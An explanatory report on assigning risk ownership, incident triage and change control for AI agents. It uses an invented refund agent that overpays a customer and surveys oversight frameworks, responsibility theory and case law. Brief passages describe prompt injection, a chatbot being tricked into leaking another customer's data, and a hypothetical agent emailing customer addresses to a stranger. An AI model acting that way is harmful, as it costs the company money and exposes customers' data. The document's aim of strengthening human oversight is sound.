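# Risk Ownership, Incident Triage and Change Control in Teams That Build and Run AI Agents

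## What engineering managers inherit and what agents change

Risk ownership, incident triage and change control are how a software team decides who answers for a risk, who acts when something goes wrong, and which changes need approval. Most engineering managers inherit these arrangements, which developed around programs that do the same thing every time they run. They work well for such programs. Many teams now also run AI agents, software in which a language model plans and carries out several steps with tools, often without anyone approving each step. An agent can pay a customer, delete a database or email a supplier before any engineer has looked at what it is doing. The old arrangements still apply to agents but fit them less well, for fairly specific reasons.

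### How a software team ordinarily manages risk

A large software product consists of components, such as a login page, a search index and a payments service. The team that builds a component is normally responsible for its faults. The risk owner is a named person in or above that team who is responsible for a risk and may accept it, reduce it or stop the activity that creates it.

Someone also has to be available at all hours to respond when a service fails. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes the usual solution, in which engineers take turns carrying a phone that rings when monitoring software detects trouble. The engineer on call agrees to start work within minutes, typically 5 for a service that customers use directly and 30 for something less urgent. These limits depend on how much uptime the company has promised. A service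 that must be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so a 30-minute response would be too slow. The engineer first triages the problem, which means working out what is wrong and how bad it is. They then either fix it or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with more authority or different knowledge, by a rule set beforehand.

Engineering teams already have scales for rating how bad an incident is. *Severity Levels*, published by the alerting software company PagerDuty, has five levels, which determine how fast people respond and who is told. A SEV-1 is a critical fault that affects a large number of customers or exposes their data, so executives are brought in and the public is notified. A SEV-3 is a partial loss of function, and the team that owns the service gets an urgent page. A SEV-5 is a cosmetic bug and gets a ticket. Staff who can't decide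 between two levels pick the higher one and debate it afterwards. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* has three levels and separates the top two by whether a service is down for all customers or only some. Both scales mostly measure how many people can't use the product, which doesn't capture the harm when an agent pays out the wrong sums but the product still works.

Teams also keep a record of what changes went live, when, and who approved them. This record is most useful during an incident, because the most likely cause of a new fault is a recent change, and the quickest remedy is rollback, which means returning the system to an earlier version. PagerDuty tells engineers to roll back whenever a SEV-3 appears to come from a recent deployment. Google's *Incident Response* recommends rollback even before anyone understands the fault, if its timing matches a release.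 The same chapter describes an outage that stopped customers in Europe from creating new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Soon after joining the response, a senior engineer compared the time of the day's release with the time of the alerts and ruled the release out. The cause was a corrupt file in a storage system run by a different Google team, and it took on-call engineers from six teams to find and remove it. After an incident, teams write a post-incident review, an account of what happened, why, and what will change, usually without blaming individuals.

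When several people work on one task, managers often draw up a RACI chart. It lists tasks down the side and roles across the top, and a letter in each cell shows the role's part in the task. The *responsible* person does the work. The *accountable* person signs off the result and answers for it. By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person. Those *consulted* give their opinion beforehand, and those *informed* are told the result. For a database upgrade, an engineer might be responsible, the team's manager accountable, the security team consulted and customer support informed.

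*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) spells out three assumptions behind all this: software given the same input behaves the same way, changes are separate events that someone can look up, and every component can be traced to an owner. The six teams hunting for one corrupt file suggest that the third assumption was never perfectly true, though it was true enough for a company to operate on.

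### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, lists the parts of an agent. The model is the language model that interprets a request and selects the next step. The instructions are ordinary text that sets out the agent's role and limits. Memory is the information the agent keeps from earlier work. Tools are the functions the agent uses to act on other systems, such as looking up an order, writing to a file or sending money. The other parts are planning, the protocols that connect agents to tools, access controls and logs. The four main parts matter to a manager because a different group of people may be able to change each one.

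In an invented example, a retailer's support team runs an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds of up to $200. The team wrote the agent's instructions and rents the model from an AI company, which runs it on its own computers. A second team, payments, owns the tool that sends the money. The tool has a tool contract, which is a declaration of what it does, including its inputs, outputs and side effects. Under this contract, the tool takes an order number and an amount, sends the money, and returns a confirmation. A third team, finance, records each refund in a ledger as settled fact. A team boundary is the point where one team's agent output becomes another team's input, and each refund in this company crosses two.

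IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent may do, which depends on its tools and the permissions it has for them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides on its own, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to auditing the results after the agent has worked unattended. In between, a person might approve all the significant steps, or only the critical ones, such as a payment above a set sum.

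Autonomy and action-space can vary independently. A research agent that plans its own investigation but can only read order histories has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space, and the worst it can produce is a wrong answer. An agent that follows a rigid script but can move money has little autonomy and a large action-space. The refund agent can move money and decides alone on refunds up to $200. Its manager could cut the limit to $50, which shrinks the action-space, or keep the limit and have a clerk approve anything over $50, which reduces the autonomy. Neither setting covers everything. For example, two $180 refunds on a single $180 order would each pass a $200 check. Engineers who look only at individual calls will miss this, because the harm comes from the action chain, the sequence of tool calls an agent makes in one run.

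### The same request, a different result

Ordinary testing assumes that a program that passes today will pass tomorrow if nobody changes it. That assumption doesn't hold for agents. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of an agent on the same 100 tasks, with the same prompts and with the model's temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness, at zero. The agent completed 88 tasks in the first run and 91 in the second. Six tasks that succeeded in the first run failed in the second, and nine that had failed succeeded, so 15 results changed although the totals were close. Two runs are too few to estimate the usual amount of variation, as the paper notes, but they show that an agent's overall success rate can stay nearly the same while its results on individual tasks change.

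The gap can be much wider. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to operate a computer through its screen. Over ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how consistently AI agents perform the same task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and the larger ones were often no more consistent than the smaller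 ones.

One of their two test sets, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds, is close to the refund agent's job. For every model, the most common kind of violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and severe violations were rare. The set had only 26 usable tasks and a language model judged the results, so it's decent evidence about which error a manager should expect, but not a good source for an expected error rate.

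Long tasks make matters worse, and here simple arithmetic is enough. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to handle a complaint and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 20 go right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one run in five contains a mistake, although every single step looks excellent. To get the whole run right 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The sum assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure spoils the run. An agent that notices and repairs its own slips will beat 82%, and failures that cluster in a few hard cases will also leave more runs clean.

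How much any of this matters depends on the agent's autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its output, but unacceptable when it works unattended. Unpredictable failure also changes what an on-call engineer can learn from replaying an incident. If she replays the complaint that led to a wrong refund and gets the right result, that would strongly suggest in ordinary software that someone had already fixed the fault, but it is very weak evidence of a fix in an agent.

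### Changes that nobody on the team made

When a team uses someone else's software library, it normally picks a version, tests it and decides to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with rented models, which the supplier can alter without changing the address or version name. The result is a silent change, meaning a change in an agent's behaviour that does not appear in the team's release or change records. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a similar term more narrowly, for changes that the supplier has not disclosed to the public. In the broader sense used here, even a change that the supplier has announced is silent to the support team if nobody there read the announcement.

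Suppliers sometimes change which model a name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8 from 8 October 2026. Abraham and Bucknall document that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the underlying model. To guard against such changes, a team can request a fixed, dated version, and all nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned names. However, only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to, and none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

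Keeping a model version fixed also only postpones the change. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down a dated version of GPT-4.1, so teams using it had until January 2027 to move. A team can at least plan for a change when it knows the date.

The risk of a model changing without notice depends heavily on the supplier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 rented model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from ten suppliers over more than four months. The checks compare the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, which tend to shift when the model changes. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks and none across 19 at OpenAI.

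Other parts of the system can also change besides the model. An engineer can reword the instructions in a minute, and the edit may alter how the agent handles every kind of complaint. The payments team can change how its tool treats partial refunds. The agent's memory fills up with old cases. Iyer counts all of these as ways risk can shift between deployments, while the list of releases stays the same.

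Agents also make rollback harder. The support team can restore yesterday's instructions, but it can't restore a model hosted by another company unless that company still offers the old version. No rollback returns the money, which customers have already received and finance has booked. Somebody must do the reconciliation, which means correcting records, payments or messages that others have already acted on.

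### Who owns a wrong refund?

Late on a Saturday a customer writes in about a broken $18 mug, and the agent refunds $180. The sum is under the limit. The payments tool does what its contract declares. No component has crashed, so nobody's phone rings, and an accountant notices on Tuesday. A case can be made against any of these people:

- the engineer who wrote the instructions and never told the agent to compare the refund with the price paid
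- the support team's manager, who let the agent go live with a $200 limit and no human check below it
- the AI company, especially if the model changed that week
- the payments team, whose tool accepted a refund larger than the purchase
- the finance team, which let its ledger take the figure as correct
- the security team, if the customer had planted text in the complaint to trick the agent
- the executive who decided that software should issue refunds at all
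- whoever was on call, once somebody had reported the problem and the agent was still paying people

If a clerk had clicked "approve", the clerk would be on the list too, probably near the top.

Iyer names a shorter list of candidates (the model, the author of the prompt, the owner of the tool contract and the manager who gave approval) and argues that no standard RACI chart cleanly settles the matter. For a company this small, listing the support manager as accountable is probably the right place to start. But a RACI chart assigns people to tasks, and here software carries out the task. Software can't answer for anything, so the "responsible" cell is either empty or names someone who was asleep at the time. The support manager would also be accountable for an outcome that three other groups can change without telling her. She doesn't control the model or the payments tool and may never see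 the ledger.

### Between policy and threat lists

There is plenty of published material on AI risk, and much of it would apply to this retailer. Laws and general standards, such as the EU's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, are broader than the team's decisions and set out what an organisation has to achieve. Technical lists of threats, such as the guidance on agents from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, are more detailed than those decisions. They explain how things go wrong inside a system, for example through prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads.

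A law may require human oversight of certain systems, and a threat list will warn the support team about hostile complaints. The retailer still has to decide who holds containment authority on a Saturday night, meaning the right to stop the agent, withdraw its access or freeze a release without asking anyone else. It also has to decide whether payments must tell support before changing the refund tool, and who phones finance when the figures are wrong. These decisions about roles, authority and procedure make up the organisational layer, which Iyer argues earlier work has neglected. They fall to the engineering manager because the people who write laws and threat lists don't know which teams the retailer has.

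## Who owns the risk: theory, guidance and law

At least eight people or groups could take the blame for the overpaid mug. Philosophers and political theorists wrote about cases like this long before anyone sold an AI agent, and their work helps explain why nobody, or the wrong person, is so often held responsible for a harm. Regulators and standards bodies have since published advice on whom to put in charge, and courts and legislators have settled a few points that a company can't decide for itself.

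### Many hands

Many officials usually contribute to a government policy, so when it goes wrong, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People tend to blame either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have had no way to prevent the harm, and collective blame treats careful and careless members alike.

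Thompson's alternative is to judge each person separately. A person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines the excuses that people in organisations offer. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because everyone involved could use it and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, but it has limits. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake can still be responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

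This standard is fairly demanding for the manager of the refund agent. She could not have known that one customer would get $180 for an $18 mug, but she had good reason to expect that kind of error, because wrong charges and refunds topped the list of violations in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues. The engineer who wrote the instructions isn't excused just because any colleague would have written the same ones. The manager and the engineer can both be at fault. Thompson (2004) notes in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without their shares adding up like damages in a court case.

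Thompson accepts that judging individuals has limits, because each person's fault often looks tiny beside the harm the organisation did. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when they see a defect. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent of the organisation and know it well, but the people who know it best usually depend on it. Thompson admits that appointing overseers also adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

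He criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to pass judgment on any individual, because a report that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. His criticism can be reconciled with the software industry's habit of reviewing incidents without blame if reviews still record who had the power to prevent the harm and what they knew.

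### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues, more radically, that for some harms no one is responsible. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide, and having alternatives to choose from. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for what it does within those specifications, and the maker is responsible for anything else it does.

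This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery, because nobody can write down in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift system that adapts to traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible, and the same reasoning applies to the operator.

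Matthias's premise only partly fits the refund agent. The retailer's rented model does not normally rewrite itself as it reads complaints, and people make most changes to the agent. But the agent's results vary even when nobody has changed anything, so its manager is about as unable to predict a given refund as Matthias's lift-maker is to predict a given wait.

The main reply to the gap argument is that deploying the system is itself a choice, and someone is responsible for it. Nobody predicted the $180 refund, but people had ordinary control over the decisions to let an unpredictable system issue refunds, connect it to the payments tool, set the limit at $200 and have no clerk review refunds below that.

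Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly warn of their dangers, but he treats that as a separate matter and doubts that a safer system would have been available. In another footnote he argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error.

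The disagreement is mostly about the point in that second footnote. There is a gap if responsibility requires predicting the particular error, but it mostly closes if it is enough to know roughly what kinds of error will happen and how often. The second view seems much closer to how people already judge businesses. An airline that overbooks its flights doesn't know which passengers will lose their seats, and nobody thinks this excuses the airline. Matthias also assumes that society can't do without machines of this kind, which is hard to believe of machines that issue refunds, since clerks can issue them.

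The reply doesn't cover every harm. A manager who accepted some wrong refunds did not also accept that the agent would email customers' addresses to a stranger. If no competent person would have expected that kind of harm, whoever deployed the system has a decent excuse, and there may be some harm that nobody answers for. Philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. Champagne (2025) defends the importance of responsibility gaps against a recent attempt to play them down. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

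Without settling the dispute, a manager can shrink the remainder by writing down before launch which errors she expects and is willing to accept. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) has useful questions for this, including who would be affected first, what the early warning signs would be, and when to shut the system down.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

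One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but chose not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error.

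Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who had 4 minutes and 20 seconds before impact. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the stall warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

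Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but argues that designers, managers and regulators shared control of these systems while most of the blame went to the people nearest the controls. Two accidents picked to illustrate an idea can't show how often this happens, and she gives a counterexample herself. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents had become public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects misplaced blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. This is a reason to distrust the first explanation of any agent incident, such as when Amazon attributes an outage involving its own coding agent to "user error".

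### Knowledge, authority and time

These arguments suggest a practical test for anyone a company names as a risk owner, although none of the three writers puts it this way. The owner needs to know what the agent is doing and what kinds of error to expect, have the authority to change or stop it, and have enough time to act before the harm is done. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked knowledge and, Elish adds, authority. The Air France pilots had the authority and, in principle, the information, but very little time to make sense of it.

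A clerk who has to approve the agent's refunds at 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is probably too little to open the order, find the price and compare it with the refund. If she also sees only the refund amount and her manager complains about delays, she fails the test in all three ways. Naming her as the owner would give the company someone to blame but do little to prevent wrong refunds.

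The support manager comes closer to passing the test, but she doesn't pass yet. She can lower the limit or stop the agent, but she can't change the payments tool. She also found out about the mug on Tuesday, because an accountant noticed it. With a daily list of refunds larger than the purchase price, she would have known on Sunday. When a proposed owner fails the test, the company can either give her what she lacks or name someone else as the owner.

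### Singapore's allocation of duties

Singapore's framework for agents is specific enough for a company to try it out on its own teams. IMDA divides duties among four groups inside a company, as an illustration that each company should adapt:

- Decision makers, such as board members, executives and heads of department, set the goals, decide what agents may do and what data they may reach, and set the process for escalation.
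- Product teams, which include product managers, designers and engineers, design the agent, build and test it, monitor it after launch, and teach people how to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set the minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users, meaning anyone who relies on the agent's output in their work, use it responsibly, attend training and report faults promptly.

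IMDA advises companies to use contracts with outside suppliers to set out each side's obligations on security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. It should also ask suppliers for features such as logs of every tool call and separate credentials for each agent. If a supplier can't provide them, the company should consider another product or give the agent a narrower job.

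IMDA's four lists fit the retailer reasonably well but leave some gaps. The finance team counts as a user, which is helpful because finance staff who never talk to the agent might not think of themselves as users. The payments team has no obvious place, since it supplies a tool from inside the company. None of the lists gives anyone the right to stop the agent, although IMDA elsewhere tells companies to have procedures for taking agents offline. IMDA also wants every agent to have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A department is a weak choice because someone handling an incident at midnight on a Saturday needs a specific person to call.

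IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. A client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie lists the main changes. The new version distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build applications on it. It lists third-party agents and the complexity of the whole system as factors that raise risk. It also adds advice on managing changes so that a small edit to one agent doesn't have large effects elsewhere.

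For ownership, the most useful addition may be two measures of whether human reviewers are really reviewing: how often they reject or modify what the agent proposes, and how long they take to decide. According to IMDA, a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and fast decisions may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. A low rejection rate could also mean the agent is very good, so a manager needs to recheck a sample of approved cases before drawing conclusions from the rate.

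Two of the framework's case studies show how companies divide the work. At PwC Singapore, agents draft research sections for internal reports. A single "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for making sure that people oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model, so that users don't have to. Specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it, so a wrong output remains only a draft until a human accepts it.

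Dayos, a software company, lets an agent handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scoring is sensible, but it treats some access requests as fully reversible and lets them through without an engineer. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't undo whatever the wrong person read in the meantime.

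The companies supplied these accounts themselves. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but neither company gives the number of errors before and after the change. Published guidance generally has the same limit, since it describes what regulators and experts recommend, and sometimes what companies say they do, without showing what works.

### Security agencies and general standards

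In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The advice lists accountability as one of five kinds of risk that AI agents bring. In its example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

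The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They also want the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They don't say which role should own the risk, but they recommend managing agents within an organisation's existing security arrangements, which is a reason not to appoint a separate "AI owner" who has no power over the systems involved.

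The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious than Singapore about what agents should do at all. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent would be hard to fit within that advice, and IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company might require human approval. The retailer may still have good reasons to let the agent pay out up to $200 unattended, since the sums are small and a clerk costs money. But a named person should sign to accept the risk, because official advice warns about it.

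The older general standards focus less on agents than on how an organisation should assign responsibility. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern deals with the organisation itself, which should document roles and lines of communication, train the people who hold those roles, and keep an inventory of its AI systems. Executive leaders should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The function also covers suppliers, including contingency plans for when a third party's high-risk system fails. A retailer could follow all of this and still not know who may stop the refund agent, because NIST leaves the assignment of responsibility to each organisation.

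ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers similar topics, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies with it. It sets requirements for a management system, the policies, roles and regular checks through which an organisation runs its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities and tell people about them. The organisation must assess its risks, plan how to address them, and have designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. It must also audit itself at planned intervals. The approval step is useful because it ties the acceptance of a risk to a person and a date. A certificate is much stronger evidence that a company has such a system than that a particular agent pays the right refunds.

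### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise these duties into three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors popularised the scheme in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020 as the "Three Lines Model". The first line is the team that runs the activity and owns its risks. The second line, a risk or compliance function, sets common rules, gives advice and challenges the first line's judgement. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings.

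An engineering manager whose team runs an agent belongs in the first line. She can't pass ownership to the risk function by asking it to review the agent, and she shouldn't be the only person to judge whether her own controls are good enough. If the risk function started approving every edit to the agent's instructions, its staff would be helping to run the agent and would find it harder to criticise the result. Security teams often face this conflict because they build some safeguards and assess others.

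After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing banking for good* that the three lines scheme had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that the scheme had blurred responsibilities, and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. Since 2016, UK rules have required each senior bank manager to have a written statement of what they are responsible for. A small retailer with no risk function or auditor can still get part of the scheme's benefit by having a manager from outside the support team, perhaps in finance, review the agent's limits and losses every few months.

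### What the law fixes

Companies have some freedom to divide responsibility internally, but they can't use that division to avoid answering to a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, is an example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page on the same website explained. Air Canada refused to pay.

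Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

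The decision is decent evidence of how a tribunal reacts when a company tries to blame its software, although it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only answered questions. If the refund agent promises a customer money and the retailer won't pay, the retailer should not expect to win by blaming the agent. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible but did not address who inside the company should have checked the chatbot's answers, leaving that for the company to decide.

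The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating who oversees AI inside an organisation. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, when the system counts as high-risk. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to the test of knowledge, authority and time. The article doesn't list time, but a company that gives its overseer 18 seconds per decision would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

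High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness. An agent that refunds shoppers almost certainly falls outside the category, but the same team might build one for recruitment next. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before then and postponed it (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company that will have to comply in 2027 would do well to settle the roles earlier, because training people and giving them real authority takes longer than naming them.

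### One owner or several

A company can name one person to own all of an agent's risk, or split ownership by function. For example, engineering might own the instructions, payments the tool, and security the defences.

The main argument for a single owner is that someone has to weigh wrong refunds against the cost of clerks. If four functions share that decision, each may find that its own part is working, and in the mug case every function could have reported that all was well. A single owner can't excuse a failure that way, and she gives the on-call engineer one person to contact. Only experiments can show whether being named also makes her more careful.

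The argument for splitting ownership is that knowledge and control are already split. The support manager doesn't understand the payments tool as well as the people who maintain it, and she can't repair it. If she answers for everything, she may take the blame for three other teams' failures. Splitting also makes each team responsible for the part it can change. Its weakness is that checks can fall between teams, because each can reasonably believe that another was responsible for comparing the refund with the price.

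The better arrangement for most teams is probably one owner for the outcome, with separate owners for the parts. The support manager answers for wrong refunds overall, and the payments manager answers for the tool. This only works if the support manager gains something in return for the wider responsibility, namely the right to stop using a part that she doesn't control and to hear about changes to it in advance. The argument rests on reasoning and on arrangements such as PwC's, and there is no trial comparing the options. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

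| Matter | Who answers for it | What they may do without asking | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether software should issue refunds at all, and what losses are tolerable | Head of customer operations | End the project or set a monthly ceiling on losses | Support manager and finance |
| Wrong refunds overall | Support manager, as risk owner | Lower the limit, add a clerk or stop the agent | Head of customer operations |
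| Instructions, tests and notices from the model's supplier | Support team's lead engineer | Restore earlier instructions or delay a release | Support manager |
| The refund tool and its contract | Payments manager | Reject refunds above the purchase price or cut off the agent | Support manager, before any planned change |
| Ledger entries and reconciliation | Finance manager | Hold suspicious refunds out of the ledger and correct entries | Support manager |
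| Complaints that try to trick the agent | Security lead | Withdraw the agent's access | Support manager |
| Stopping the agent outside office hours | Engineer on call | Stop the agent on reasonable suspicion | Support manager, the same night |

Several people in this table can stop the agent, but only the support manager should be able to restart it. A needless stop delays some refunds, while a hasty restart could send out more money that finance then has to recover. The engineer on call needs an assurance that nobody will punish an unnecessary stop, or they won't use their right to stop the agent.

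The lead engineer's row includes the supplier's notices, which are easy to miss if everyone assumes a colleague reads them. The support manager also needs a deputy who has the same powers when she is on leave. An owner who can't be reached on a Saturday night fails the test on time alone, even if she knows a lot about refunds.

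## How published guidance classifies, triages and escalates agent incidents

The retailer's engineer on call may stop the refund agent on reasonable suspicion, but ordinary monitoring often won't give her grounds for it. It checks for crashes, error messages, slow responses and services that don't answer, and the $180 refund for the mug caused none of these. The agent had permission to pay, and the harm came entirely from the refund being inappropriate.

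### Why no alert goes off

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how attacks can also look like normal activity. If someone tricks a company's chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network logs the request with response code 200, the standard code for success. Honest mistakes look the same. Slow changes are even harder to notice. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services lists silent drift in a model's behaviour among the failures that may not set off conventional alerts, in the programme of a US government workshop (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026).

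Microsoft's security staff warn that companies without the right signals may first hear of an AI incident from customer complaints or social media. The retailer can't rely on complaints, because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

A daily list of refunds larger than the purchase price is more dependable, because it compares the agent's results with a record the agent didn't create. Finance has to total the refunds on each order, or the list will miss repeated refunds that are each within the price. Even then, a customer who is owed $20 on a $100 order and gets it twice won't appear. Because the list is daily, a fault can also continue for up to a day before anyone sees it.

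### What counts as an incident

Whoever reads that list has to decide whether it shows an incident or a bookkeeping error. American organisations usually take their definition of an incident from SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Under that definition, an event is an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". It is also an incident if it breaks, or is about to break, the law or the organisation's security or acceptable-use policies.

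NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that the existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The objection is strong against the first part of the definition, because the refund agent was authorised to use the payments tool. It is weaker against the second part, because a company could write a policy that no refund may exceed the purchase price. But most people would call that a business rule, and a security team could reasonably say that it isn't responsible for an excessive refund on a mug.

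At NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. The first, "AI under attack", covers cases in which an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by planting commands in its input, stealing the model or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction without such a compromise. Examples range from criminals using a model to help build a weapon to a model that invents facts. NIST planned a workstream for each category. One would update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The overpaid mug is a malfunction that threatens neither, so even the new guidance may offer a retailer little help.

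In another workshop talk, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) pointed out that AI can be the victim of an incident, a tool for deceiving people, or a way for an attacker to do more. The working definition fully covers only AI as the victim, which would leave much of the other two roles outside the first workstream.

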